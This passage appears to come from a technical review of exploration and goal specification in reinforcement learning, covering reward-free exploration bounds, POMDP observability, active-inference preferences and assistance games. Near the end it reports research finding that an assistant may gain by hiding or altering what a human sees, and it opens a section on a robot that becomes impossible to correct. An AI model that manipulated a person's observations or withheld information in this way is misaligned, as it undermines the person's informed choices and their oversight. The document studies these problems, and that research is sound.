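Demonstrations can reduce the need to explore. In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained active inference agents on a mountain car and 15 robot-arm tasks, using only camera images and a sparse reward. The agent learned its preference prior from successful episodes instead of having it written by hand. It started with expert demonstrations, about six episodes for the tasks from the Meta-World robot benchmark and about 40 for the two tasks from the robosuite benchmark, and then updated its preferences from its own successes and failures.

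On the two robosuite tasks, R-AIF opened a door almost every time and lifted a block 40% of the time, while DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement learning method, never succeeded at either. Both methods succeeded almost every time on six of the 13 Meta-World tasks and nearly always failed on two others, taking an object apart and picking one up to place it elsewhere.

These results are weak evidence about the value of seeking information. The paper describes collecting demonstrations for R-AIF but not for DreamerV3, and a few successful examples are a large advantage when rewards are sparse. R-AIF's value function also subtracts parameter information, so the agent prefers actions whose results it can predict. The agent does receive small bonuses for varied actions and uncertain future states, but it also receives the task reward alongside the learned preference.

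### Language models that test their assumptions

Agents based on large language models face the same trade-off but have no explicit formula for it. Their training gives them a world model, which may be wrong for the machine they are operating. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) presents InfoSeeker, a planner that prompts a language model to test its assumptions before planning. The model proposes trial actions, carries them out, summarises what it has learned and then plans the task. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

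In one task, a robot arm added a constant error to every commanded position. Other planners kept issuing commands that would have worked on a correctly calibrated arm. InfoSeeker could move the arm to a few places, compare the results with its commands and correct for the difference. Other tests reversed a robot's controls, mislabeled tubes of paint, or hid what a block-stacking robot was already holding. Trial actions counted toward each agent's limit of 100 steps.

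| Task with a hidden problem | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best other planner, Gemini 2.0 Flash | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other planner, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated arm | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Contaminated paint container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Wrong paint labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack, unknown inventory | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
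| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The gain of 74 percentage points in the abstract matches the result for the miscalibrated arm with Gemini. The other gains were smaller, but InfoSeeker was ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons. Telling the other planners that something might be wrong did not close the gap. With that warning, the best of them reached 28% on the single stack, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. The benchmark is small and hand-made, and both language models are well behind current ones. Current models may test their assumptions with less prompting.

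InfoSeeker has no exploration weight, but Fang and Ke still decided when it should explore by placing a round of tests before every plan. The language model decides how many tests to run. InfoSeeker also needs a goal, given as a written instruction. Testing before every plan can waste steps when the hidden problem is easy to discover and the task is long. On the task with several stacks, GPT-4o succeeded about half as often with InfoSeeker as with a planner that started over after each failure.

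## What can be guaranteed if the reward comes only after exploration?

A supervisor who has not settled on a goal can let an agent explore first and give it a reward later. Theorists know almost exactly how much exploration this takes when the world is small and the agent sees the true state. If the state is hidden, the agent can need exponentially more exploration, unless its observations reveal enough about the state.

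### Two phases

In the two-phase setting of Jin and colleagues, the agent explores without a reward and then plans using only the data it recorded. The world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

If $V^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, and $V^*(r)$ is the highest total that any policy can achieve, the agent's policy $\hat\pi$ must satisfy

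$$V^*(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\le\varepsilon.$$

With high probability, the agent must be able to do this for every reward function $r$, even if the supervisor chooses each one after seeing the behaviour that the last one produced.

### Visiting every state that matters

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so an agent cannot study them all equally well. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. The agent can ignore the rest. There are at most $SH$ ignored combinations of state and step, every policy reaches each one with probability below $\delta$, and a visit affects the total reward by at most $H$. Ignoring them all therefore changes the value of a policy by at most $SH\cdot\delta\cdot H=\varepsilon/2$.

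To reach the significant states, the agent defines a reward for each combination of state and step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm finds policies that earn each reward. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it and records what happens. To plan, it counts how often each action led to each next state, uses those frequencies to estimate the transition probabilities, and computes a good policy for the supervisor's reward.

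Let $P_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ the probability that an exploration episode does so. Jin and colleagues proved that, for every policy and every significant state,

$$\frac{P_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 2SAH.$$

If the best policy for some later goal takes a particular action in half of its episodes, exploration therefore takes that action in at least a fraction $1/(4SAH)$ of its own episodes. Maximising state entropy can also produce this kind of coverage, but Jin and colleagues calculated that the number of episodes the known method would need grows as $S^5$.

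This agent has no extrinsic reward but follows $SH$ intrinsic rewards. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) replaces them with a single intrinsic reward that changes as the agent explores. The reward for taking an action in a given state at a given step is $1/(c+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already done so and $c$ is a constant, so rarely tried actions receive larger rewards.

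### The price of preparing for any reward

The method of Jin and colleagues needs $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller term. They also proved that every method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. If the reward is known from the start, the number of episodes grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$.

The extra factor of $S$ appears even at a single state where each action leads at random to one of many other states. If the agent knows the reward, it only has to estimate the average reward that follows each action, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. If the supervisor may later reward any set of destinations, the agent has to learn the probability of every destination, which takes about $S/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. The lower bound comes from a world where a branching tree leads to many such states, and the agent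 may need to reach any of them, depending on the later reward.

Ridel and Cohen closed the remaining gap for worlds whose rules can differ from step to step. They let the agent wait at the root of the tree, so that it meets different probabilities depending on when it leaves. A later reward can require it to leave at any particular step, so it has about $H$ times as much to learn. The lower bound becomes

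$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which an algorithm by Pierre Ménard and colleagues had already matched in 2021, apart from constants and logarithms.

The table applies the formulas to a world with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, or 2% of the highest possible total reward. The ratios are more meaningful than the totals, because the totals leave out constants and most logarithms and describe the worst case.

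| What the agent must plan for | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known during exploration | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| $M=100$ rewards, known during exploration | $SAH^3\ln M/\varepsilon^2$ | 46 million |
| Any reward, supplied after exploration | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 billion |

Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reward-free exploration needs less data than learning each task from scratch once there are more than roughly $S$ tasks, which is 100 here. But a supervisor who can list the tasks in advance can get by with much less data by using the algorithm in Chen and Zhang's *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It shares its data between all the rewards on the list and concentrates on those it has learned least well. The second row of the table shows how much data it needs.

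Chen and Zhang also adapted the earlier lower bounds to show that the number of samples needed must grow with $\log M$ until $\log M reaches about $S$. So if the list of rewards is exponentially long, even an agent that knows all of them from the start needs the full factor of $S$. This suggests that the factor comes mainly from preparing for a vast number of rewards, and that exploring without seeing the reward adds little.

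A supervisor could also fix a list of moderate length but keep it from the agent during exploration. For this case, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^4}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. The first term matches the cost of a single known reward. The second is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 in the example. At a tolerance of 0.2 it comes to 2 billion episodes, so preparing for every reward would be no more expensive. Nobody has yet matched the lower bound at such tolerances when the list is hidden.

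### When similar states behave alike

These formulas are useless for a world with infinitely many states. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study linear Markov decision processes, where the agent can generalise from one state to another. A known function $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, and the transition probabilities are linear in those numbers:

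$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s').$$

The agent has to learn $\mu_h$. One algorithm gathers data in every direction of the $d$-dimensional space, with less precision in directions that are hard to reach. It needs about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes without a reward. An agent that knows the reward from the start provably needs at least about $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the two settings differ by at most powers of $H$.

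The gap disappears because knowing the reward no longer helps in the worst case, and reward-free exploration still needs a lot of data. Any finite world fits this description with $d=SA$, but then $d^2=S^2A^2$, which is more than either kind of agent needs in a finite world. The guarantee also covers only rewards that are linear in the features, and it requires a designer to know suitable features in advance and the agent to see the state.

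### A lock that gives no feedback

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a world with a hidden state where no method can explore efficiently. It works like a combination lock. The hidden state starts "good", but if the agent presses one wrong key at any step, it turns "bad" for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the end, when the agent sees whether the lock has opened.

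Suppose the lock has four keys and a code of 20 presses. There are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible codes, and a failed attempt rules out only one. The agent needs about 550 billion episodes for an even chance of opening the lock. If it could see the state after each press, it would need at most 61 episodes, because it could find the correct keys one at a time.

Seeking information does not help the agent open the lock. The agent is missing 40 bits about the code, and its first attempt has an expected gain of about $4\times10^{-11}$ bits, whichever code it tries. A reward for opening the lock does not help either, since it arrives only once the agent has succeeded.

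### Observations that reveal enough

We can now add a light that turns green with probability 0.55 after a press that leaves the state good and 0.45 after one that leaves it bad. One flash is weak evidence, but the agent can test each key many times. It tries all four keys 500 times in the first position, keeps the one with the most green flashes, and moves on to the next position. This takes 40,000 episodes and finds the whole code with about 95% probability.

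Observability conditions require every hidden state to leave some such trace. If $b$ and $b'$ are two beliefs about the state, the simplest version requires

$$\sum_o\big|P(o\mid b)-P(o\mid b')\big|\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_s\big|b(s)-b'(s)\big|$$

for some $\alpha>0$. In words, different beliefs must predict noticeably different observations. The lock without a light has $\alpha=0$, the lock with the unreliable light has $\alpha=0.1$, and a perfectly reliable light would give $\alpha=1$. Liu and colleagues use a closely related condition, which they call "weakly revealing". They proved that an agent can then learn a nearly optimal policy for a known reward in a number of episodes that is polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of possible observations. Some dependence on $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable, because a lock with a sufficiently faint light is as hard as one without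 a light.

A single observation may not be enough to identify the state, even in a simple world. In the four-square example from the start, three squares look alike, but the observations before and after a move can tell them apart because the chance of seeing the star next depends on the square and the direction. A weaker condition therefore requires only that $m$ consecutive observations, together with the actions between them, reveal the state. The number of episodes needed then grows with $A^m$, since the agent may have to try every short sequence of actions to find a revealing one. Liu and colleagues proved that this exponential growth in $m$ is unavoidable in general.

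*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) places a lock with faint clues behind a tree of visible states. The agent has to find both the right way into the lock and its code, so the lower bound also grows with the number of states, actions and steps.

A different condition, decodability, requires the last $m$ observations and actions to determine the current state exactly. Neither condition implies the other. The lock without a light is decodable if $m$ covers the whole episode, because the agent's key presses determine the state. But $A^m$ is then the number of possible codes, so the guarantee is no better than the one from trying every code.

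### Keeping every model that fits

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extends the two-phase guarantee to tasks with hidden states. Its reward-free algorithm, a variant of optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), starts with a set of candidate world models that is assumed to include the true one.

After each round, the agent calculates how probable each model $\theta$ makes all the data so far. It keeps the models whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the best:

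$$\mathcal B=\Big\{\theta:\sum_{(\pi,\tau)}\ln P_\theta^\pi(\tau)\ \ge\ \max_{\theta'}\sum_{(\pi,\tau)}\ln P_{\theta'}^\pi(\tau)-\beta\Big\},$$

where $\tau$ is the record of an episode in which the agent followed policy $\pi$. With $\beta=5$, for example, a model survives if it makes the data at least 1/148 as probable as the best model does. A designer chooses $\beta$ large enough that the true model is very likely to survive.

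The agent then looks for the policy on which two surviving models disagree most:

$$\pi_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_\pi\ \max_{\theta,\theta'\in\mathcal B}\ d_{TV}\big(P_\theta^\pi,P_{\theta'}^\pi\big).$$

The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The agent runs this policy, or versions of it that switch partway through to test sequences of actions, and adds the results to its data. After enough rounds, it returns any surviving model.

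It doesn't matter which surviving model is used, because by the end of exploration they all predict nearly the same results as the true model for every policy. If two of them still made very different predictions for some policy, the agent would have run that policy, and the results would probably have ruled out at least one of them.

Suppose that the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and that the returned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in total variation for every policy. It then misjudges the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\hat V$ is the value according to the model, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximises it, and $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy, then

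$$V(\pi^*)\le\hat V(\pi^*)+\varepsilon\le\hat V(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\le V(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon.$$

The agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by planning with the learned model, whatever reward the supervisor chooses. For observable problems, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in $S$, $A^m$, $H$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\varepsilon$ and a measure of how varied the candidate models are. These bounds are too loose to show how many extra episodes the agent needs when the state is hidden because it doesn't know the reward.

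The algorithm resembles the earlier agents that seek disagreement within an ensemble, but it considers every candidate model that fits the data instead of a few that can all be wrong in the same way. If the designer leaves the true model out of the candidates, all those that fit the data may still make the same wrong predictions.

### Continuous spaces and computing time

The guarantees in *Optimistic MLE* cover continuous observations, such as sensor readings with bell-shaped noise, because the bounds do not depend on the number of possible observations. The number of actions must be finite. For observable problems, the number of hidden states must also be finite, because the number of episodes grows with it. For decodable problems, the number of episodes depends instead on the rank of the world's dynamics, which can stay small even when there are very many hidden states.

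None of these results covers the walking robot that senses only velocities, because its posture and forces are both continuous. A designer could allow just three levels of force at each of three joints, which gives 27 actions, but $A^m$ is already 531,441 for $m=4$. If the designer knows a few test movements that reveal the posture, the number of those movements can replace $A^m$ in the bound. If the floor is the same everywhere, the robot's starting location can't be inferred from any series of velocity readings, so the observability condition fails unless the designer leaves location out of the state.

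Even where the guarantees apply, the computation is usually infeasible. Finding the best policy for a fully known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. OMLE also has to search through models. According to Liu, Chung and colleagues, a simple version that lists the candidate models takes time exponential in $HS^2A+HSO$, where $O$ is the number of possible observations. With ten states, ten observations, four actions and ten steps, that expression equals 5,000, and $e^{5000}$ has more than 2,000 digits. The reward-free version has to compare pairs of models across all policies.

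In 2022, Noah Golowich and colleagues found faster algorithms for planning and learning in observable problems. Their running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. However, their learning algorithm needs more episodes than OMLE. Practical agents such as those of Keller and colleagues, which also explore before they receive a task reward, use neural networks and have no such guarantee.

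### A postponed reward

After exploration, the agent has a model but no goal. It might be able to use the model to plan equally well for carrying a box to the door or for keeping the box away from the door. No single policy could serve both goals, and nothing in the data favours either one.

When the state is hidden, the supervisor's reward must be a function of the agent's observations and actions, so it cannot directly depend on a fact that never shows up in the observations. The supervisor still has to write a reward, but the guarantee lets them write it after exploration and revise it without exploring further.

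## What must a supervisor still specify?

A supervisor who prefers one outcome to its opposite has to convey that preference to the agent. Without a reward, the preference has to come from the rest of the design, from examples, or from what the agent learns by interacting with a person.

### One policy cannot suit opposite rewards

Suppose an agent chooses its policy $\pi$ without any information about the supervisor's reward $r$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return under $r$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest expected returns any policy can achieve. The agent's regret is $M-J(\pi)$.

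Now suppose the supervisor had wanted the opposite, so that the reward was $-r$. The agent would have chosen the same policy, because it knew nothing about the reward in either case. Its return would be $-J(\pi)$, the best possible return would be $-m$, and its regret would be $J(\pi)-m$. The two regrets add up to the whole range of achievable return:

$$\big[M-J(\pi)\big]+\big[J(\pi)-m\big]=M-m.$$

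At least one of them is therefore half the range or more. This also holds when the state is hidden or the agent acts at random, as long as nothing the agent observes depends on which reward the supervisor wants.

For example, suppose a robot can travel up to 100 metres forward or backward in an episode. If the reward is the distance it travels in the direction the supervisor wants, the reward can fall anywhere from −100 to 100 metres, a range of 200 metres.

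| What the robot does | Regret if the supervisor wants forward (m) | Regret if the supervisor wants backward (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs 100 m forward | 0 | 200 |
| Runs 60 m forward | 40 | 160 |
| Stands still | 100 | 100 |
| Explores and ends 10 m behind the start | 110 | 90 |

Even if the robot learns everything about its joints and the floor, its average regret over the two rewards is still 100 metres. More possible goals make the worst case worse. If the supervisor could want the robot to finish in any one of ten rooms, there is some room where it finishes at most 10% of the time, because its chances of finishing in each room add up to at most one. An agent that receives the reward after exploring avoids this problem because it chooses its final policy once it knows the reward.

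### When learning and success coincide

An agent that ignores the reward can still do very well on a particular task. Let $I(\pi)$ be the total information that a policy gains, and suppose that for every policy the return is within $\delta$ of $c\,I(\pi)+b$, where $c$ is positive. If $\pi_I$ is the policy that gains the most information and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task, then

$$J(\pi_I)\ \ge\ c\,I(\pi_I)+b-\delta\ \ge\ c\,I(\pi^*)+b-\delta\ \ge\ M-2\delta.$$

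If the score in a game like Breakout runs from 0 to 400 and tracks information gain to within 20 points, an agent that seeks only information will score at least 360. The same agent would be close to the worst possible for a supervisor who wanted to keep the bricks intact.

A supervisor must still judge whether learning more goes with success in a given task. A supervisor who would choose a curious agent to search a building, but not to guard a shelf of glasses, is already using knowledge of the goal.

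### Where a goal can hide in the design

If an agent without a reward reliably does what the supervisor wants rather than the opposite, something else must explain why. The explanation may be a fact about the world, as when progress in a game reveals new scenery, or a choice the designer made with the goal in mind. We can test for such a choice by asking whether the designer would have chosen differently if the supervisor had wanted the opposite.

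The table lists the many choices that Nuijten and de Vries made for an agent built to swing up pendulums and poles. They used the same configuration for all four problems, except for the episode length. The last row specifies the agent's task, and a designer who removed it would still have to make the other choices.

| Choice | Setting | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | After 300 to 500 steps, whatever happens | Whether failing or finishing costs the agent anything |
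| Resets | The system starts at rest at the bottom | Which situations the agent meets most often |
| Sensors | Positions, angles and velocities, with small errors | What the agent can find out |
| Latent space | As many dimensions as the observation | What the agent can represent as part of the state |
| Noise model | Equal noise in every state | How much the agent expects to learn from an outcome |
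| Horizon | 40 steps | How far away a discovery can be and still affect the plan |
| Preference prior | A known reward function with a fixed scale | What the agent wants, and how much information is worth |

Ending an episode when a hopping robot falls clearly fails the check, since nobody would use that rule to teach the robot to lie down. A choice of sensors can also fail it. If a designer wants a robot to watch a door and gives it a single camera pointed at the door, the robot can seek visual information only about the door, so it watches the door without any reward for doing so.

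The noise model has a less obvious effect. Suppose a robot can read either a thermometer or a microphone, and its belief about each quantity is a bell curve with a variance of 1. If the designer tells the robot that an instrument has an error variance of $v$, the robot expects a reading to provide

$$\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac1v\Big)$$

nats of information. With $v=0.01$ for the thermometer and $v=1$ for the microphone, the readings are worth 2.31 and 0.35 nats, and the robot reads the thermometer. If the designer swaps the two numbers, the robot reads the microphone. Numbers that accurately describe the instruments are facts about the world and would be the same for any goal. But a designer who adjusts them until the robot behaves well is using them as a reward.

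The supervisor has to describe the goal in terms of the agent's sensors. Nuijten and de Vries never put preferences on the latent state, because the agent learns the latent coordinates, which have no fixed meaning. "Keep the glass intact" is therefore a usable instruction only if some sensor reading differs between a whole glass and a broken one.

### Is a preference easier to write than a reward?

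A supervisor who states a goal as a preference prior, which can seem more natural than assigning points, still decides how heavily to penalize deviations when choosing the prior's width. For a thermostat, the prior could be a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The agent uses the logarithm of this curve, which is a constant minus $(o-20)^2/2$, where $o$ is the temperature. A room at 23 degrees therefore incurs a penalty of 4.5 nats relative to one at 20 degrees. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the penalty falls to 1.1 nats.

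Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, write that how to set preferences "is the same question as how to design the rewards". Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, agree that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, which covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, including ones with hidden states. It shows that an agent that minimises expected free energy with a suitable planner also maximises reward, if its preferences are derived from the reward by the conversion described earlier.

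Preferences over observations are also hard to specify when the observations are complex. A supervisor can describe a preferred temperature with a bell curve, but a distribution over camera images would have to assign a probability to every possible image. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), this difficulty is why artificial agents have rarely used observation preferences, and some reuse the environment's ordinary rewards.

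Torresan and colleagues tested how much the details of a preference matter. Their agents had to cross a 3×3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, which takes four moves, and did not know in advance where each move led. They trained ten agents with each type of preference for 200 episodes. The ten agents given a preferred square for every step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Among those given only a preferred final square, performance dropped sharply around the fiftieth episode, and afterwards at least 60% reached the goal in most episodes. The agents with a preferred square for every step learned less about the rest of the grid. Their supervisor had in effect specified the route, much as a reward designer does by adding intermediate rewards.

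The agents given only the final square sometimes rated failed plans above successful ones. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the preference prior gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The agents minimise risk, which is the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states, summed over the steps of a plan.

| Plan | Total log-preference (nats) | Total risk (nats) |
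|---|---|---|
| Four moves known to reach the goal | −13.9 | 13.9 |
| Four moves with a completely unknown result | −16.4 | 7.6 |

The known route spends three steps on squares that the agent does not prefer, and each adds 4.6 nats of risk. The untried plan could lead to any of the nine squares, and this spread-out prediction is closer to the preference prior than a confident prediction of a square the agent does not prefer. An agent that minimises risk therefore chooses the untried plan, while one that treated the log-preference as an ordinary reward would take the known route. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore. The drive may be useful, but a supervisor who wrote "be at the goal" did not ask for it.

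The rule for ending episodes can also interact with preferences. With finitely many observations, risk and ambiguity are never negative, so an agent that sums EFE until the episode ends may lower its total by ending the episode early, unless the designer penalizes this. An information-seeking hopper has the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode, which keeps it upright.

### Preferences learned from experience

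The agents that Sajid and colleagues trained without rewards in 2021 form their preferences by counting. Every category of experience starts with the same count, and the agent adds to a category's count each time it encounters that category. A category's preferred probability is its share of the total count.

In a simplified version with a grey wall, a red floor and a green floor, each starts with a count of one. If the agent makes 20 observations, 14 of the wall and three of each floor colour, the counts become 15, 4 and 4. The wall's preferred probability is now 65%, and seeing it is worth 1.3 nats more than seeing either floor colour. The agent therefore looks at the wall more often, which raises its count further.

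Sajid and colleagues saw this outcome in a simulated 3D room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. Their agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and agents that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers suggest that the preference built up quickly because the agents met the walls so often. In their ice-lake game, agents explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they settled on two locations and headed straight for one of them.

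In their 2019 comparison of active inference and reinforcement learning, Sajid and colleagues had already found that an agent that learns its own preferences can come to seek either the Frisbee, the usual goal of the ice-lake game, or the holes it is supposed to avoid. This is close to the case of opposite rewards. The agent learns a goal from experience, but nothing connects that goal to what the supervisor wants.

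Sajid and colleagues (2021) write that without an extrinsic reward, the designer loses "the only clear communication channel" for defining the task. They advise against using the method where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in a self-driving car, unless a supervisor first establishes precise preferences.

### Preferences learned from experts

Shin and colleagues let an expert supply the goal, partly because handwritten preferences can penalise the right move. A common choice is a bell curve centred on the goal, but in the mountain car task the car must first drive away from the goal to climb out of the valley. When they tried this preference, the agent learned little.

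Their method trains a neural network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. The agent's reward is then

$$R_t=\ln\tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)+\text{information gain},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the network's prediction. Since the preference depends on the current observation, it can favour backing up at one moment and driving forward at another. The network learned each task's preference from 5,000 pairs of successive observations.

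Over 50 runs, the agent did about as well on the mountain car as one that copied the expert's actions directly. On the cart-pole, copying worked better. The information term made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, and on the cart-pole the agent learned faster at first without it. The agent's performance seems to have come mostly from the expert's examples.

This saves the supervisor from writing a formula, but someone must be able to show the agent what success looks like. Shin and colleagues took their demonstrations from a public collection of agents already trained with reinforcement learning, so a person had designed a reward for each task, and the new agent received it indirectly. Human demonstrations would avoid this, but they are hard to get for tasks that people cannot do, such as controlling the joints of a six-legged robot.

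### Making the reward part of the hidden state

In an assistance game, the assistant has to find out what reward the human wants. The two share a reward $R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)$, which depends on the state, both of their actions and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. If the human follows a fixed policy, the assistant can treat $\theta$ as part of the hidden state, and the game becomes an ordinary POMDP, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains. The assistant's belief state then covers what the human wants as well as the rest of the hidden state.

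The proof about opposite rewards no longer applies, because the human behaves differently under $r$ and $-r$. Suppose the assistant asks which reward is the true one and gets a correct answer with probability $q$. If it then follows the best policy for the reward named in the answer, its expected regret is $(1-q)(M-m)$ under either reward. At 85% reliability, that is 15% of the range $M-m$, compared with at least 50% in the worse case for an agent that cannot ask.

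Asking takes up the person's time, so it should also carry a penalty. Suppose an assistant has to put a box by the door or on a shelf. The reward is 10 for the right place and -10 for the wrong one. Each question subtracts 1, and the person's hurried answer is right 85% of the time.

| Initial probability that the person wants the door | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after asking, including the cost | Information gain (bits) |
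|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 0.15 |

When the probability of the door is 0.7, the assistant should ask. It would otherwise choose the door and be right 70% of the time, while following the person's answer makes it right 85% of the time. This adds 3 to the expected reward, and asking reduces the reward by only 1. When the probability is 0.9, the assistant should not ask, because it would choose the door whatever the person said. Even the answer "shelf" would lower the probability of the door only to 0.61. An agent with a bonus of 10 per bit would still ask, because the answer provides 0.15 bits. The assistant in the game, like a dual controller, needs no such bonus.

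### Paying to see the reward

The goal can also stay hidden if the reward exists but the agent does not always see it. For example, a robot may see its reward only when a person is watching or a particular sensor is on. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) model such problems as monitored Markov decision processes, in which a separate "monitor" determines when the agent sees its reward. The framework includes active reinforcement learning, where the agent can accept a penalty to see a reward.

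In the main example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor. A small coin lies at that end and a large one at the right end. The agent receives the value of any coin it collects, but sees that value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best long-run policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to discover this.

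Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning the agent assumes anything it has not tried is very good until experience proves otherwise. This works when rewards are visible. In the corridor, the optimistic agent assumes both coins are valuable and takes the nearer, smaller one. It doesn't see the reward, so it never revises its estimate and takes the same coin in every episode. It never presses the button because the button has a known penalty.

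If the coins are worth 1 and 10, for example, the optimistic agent earns 100 over 100 episodes. Another agent spends two episodes checking both coins, losing 5 each time, then always takes the large one and earns 981 in total.

Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with a rule based on counts. At time $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, $N$ times, and compares

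$$\beta_t=\frac{\ln t}{N}$$

with a fixed threshold. If $\beta_t$ is higher, the agent goes and tries that combination. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent at step 1,000 explores if it has tried anything fewer than seven times. At step 1,000,000 the figure is only 14, so exploration takes up less and less of its time. The button is one of the actions it keeps trying, so it eventually sees what both coins are worth.

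The agent provably finds the best policy eventually, and it reportedly outperformed existing methods on a set of small test environments. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every situation, that each reward is revealed in at least one situation, and that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. A supervisor still has to make these conditions hold. If no button, person or sensor ever reveals what a coin is worth, the agent can't learn its value by exploring for longer.

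Seeking information is clearly useful here because the missing information is about the goal. Parisi and colleagues note that agents that add information gain to their estimates can choose an informative action that looks bad, such as pressing the button. An agent that sought information only about the corridor could map it perfectly without learning which coin to collect.

### When the assistant and the human see different things

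In most early work on assistance games, the human and the assistant both see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each sees only part of it, and finds that an assistant that shares the human's goal may sometimes do best by hiding or changing what the human sees.

In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processors. The assistant will later have to choose a computer on the person's behalf. If both computers on offer today have ordinary processors, the person's choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the major preference by making one computer look like a graphics machine and watching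 which the person picks.

The assistant has a reason to interfere with what the person observes only because the person picks a favourite without considering what the assistant will learn from the choice. Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason disappears if both sides can send each other messages freely. A supervisor who wants an assistant to learn preferences openly should therefore provide a way to state them. The proof assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that both sides understand them, and the researchers expect real communication to fall short of this.

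Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. In a second example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth zero, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Suppose the person is more likely to err when the options are close in value, and chooses an option worth $u$ over one worth zero with probability $e^u/(1+e^u)$. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4 and earns 3.93 on average. The assistant should show the summary, since with the manual the person earns only 3.86 on average, because they often err when the better setting is worth 1.

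This conclusion depends on the model of human error. A person who can read the manual without getting confused loses nothing by having it, and may need the exact value for another decision. So the designer must specify how people make mistakes as well as what they might want.

### Recent work on learning what the human wants

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a wrong assumption about the human can make a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side. The other shape also needs a block there, but its builder could place one on top first.

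A standard robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. It expects someone building the wanted shape to choose the side every time, and someone building the other shape to choose it half the time. If its initial belief in the wanted shape is $b$, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

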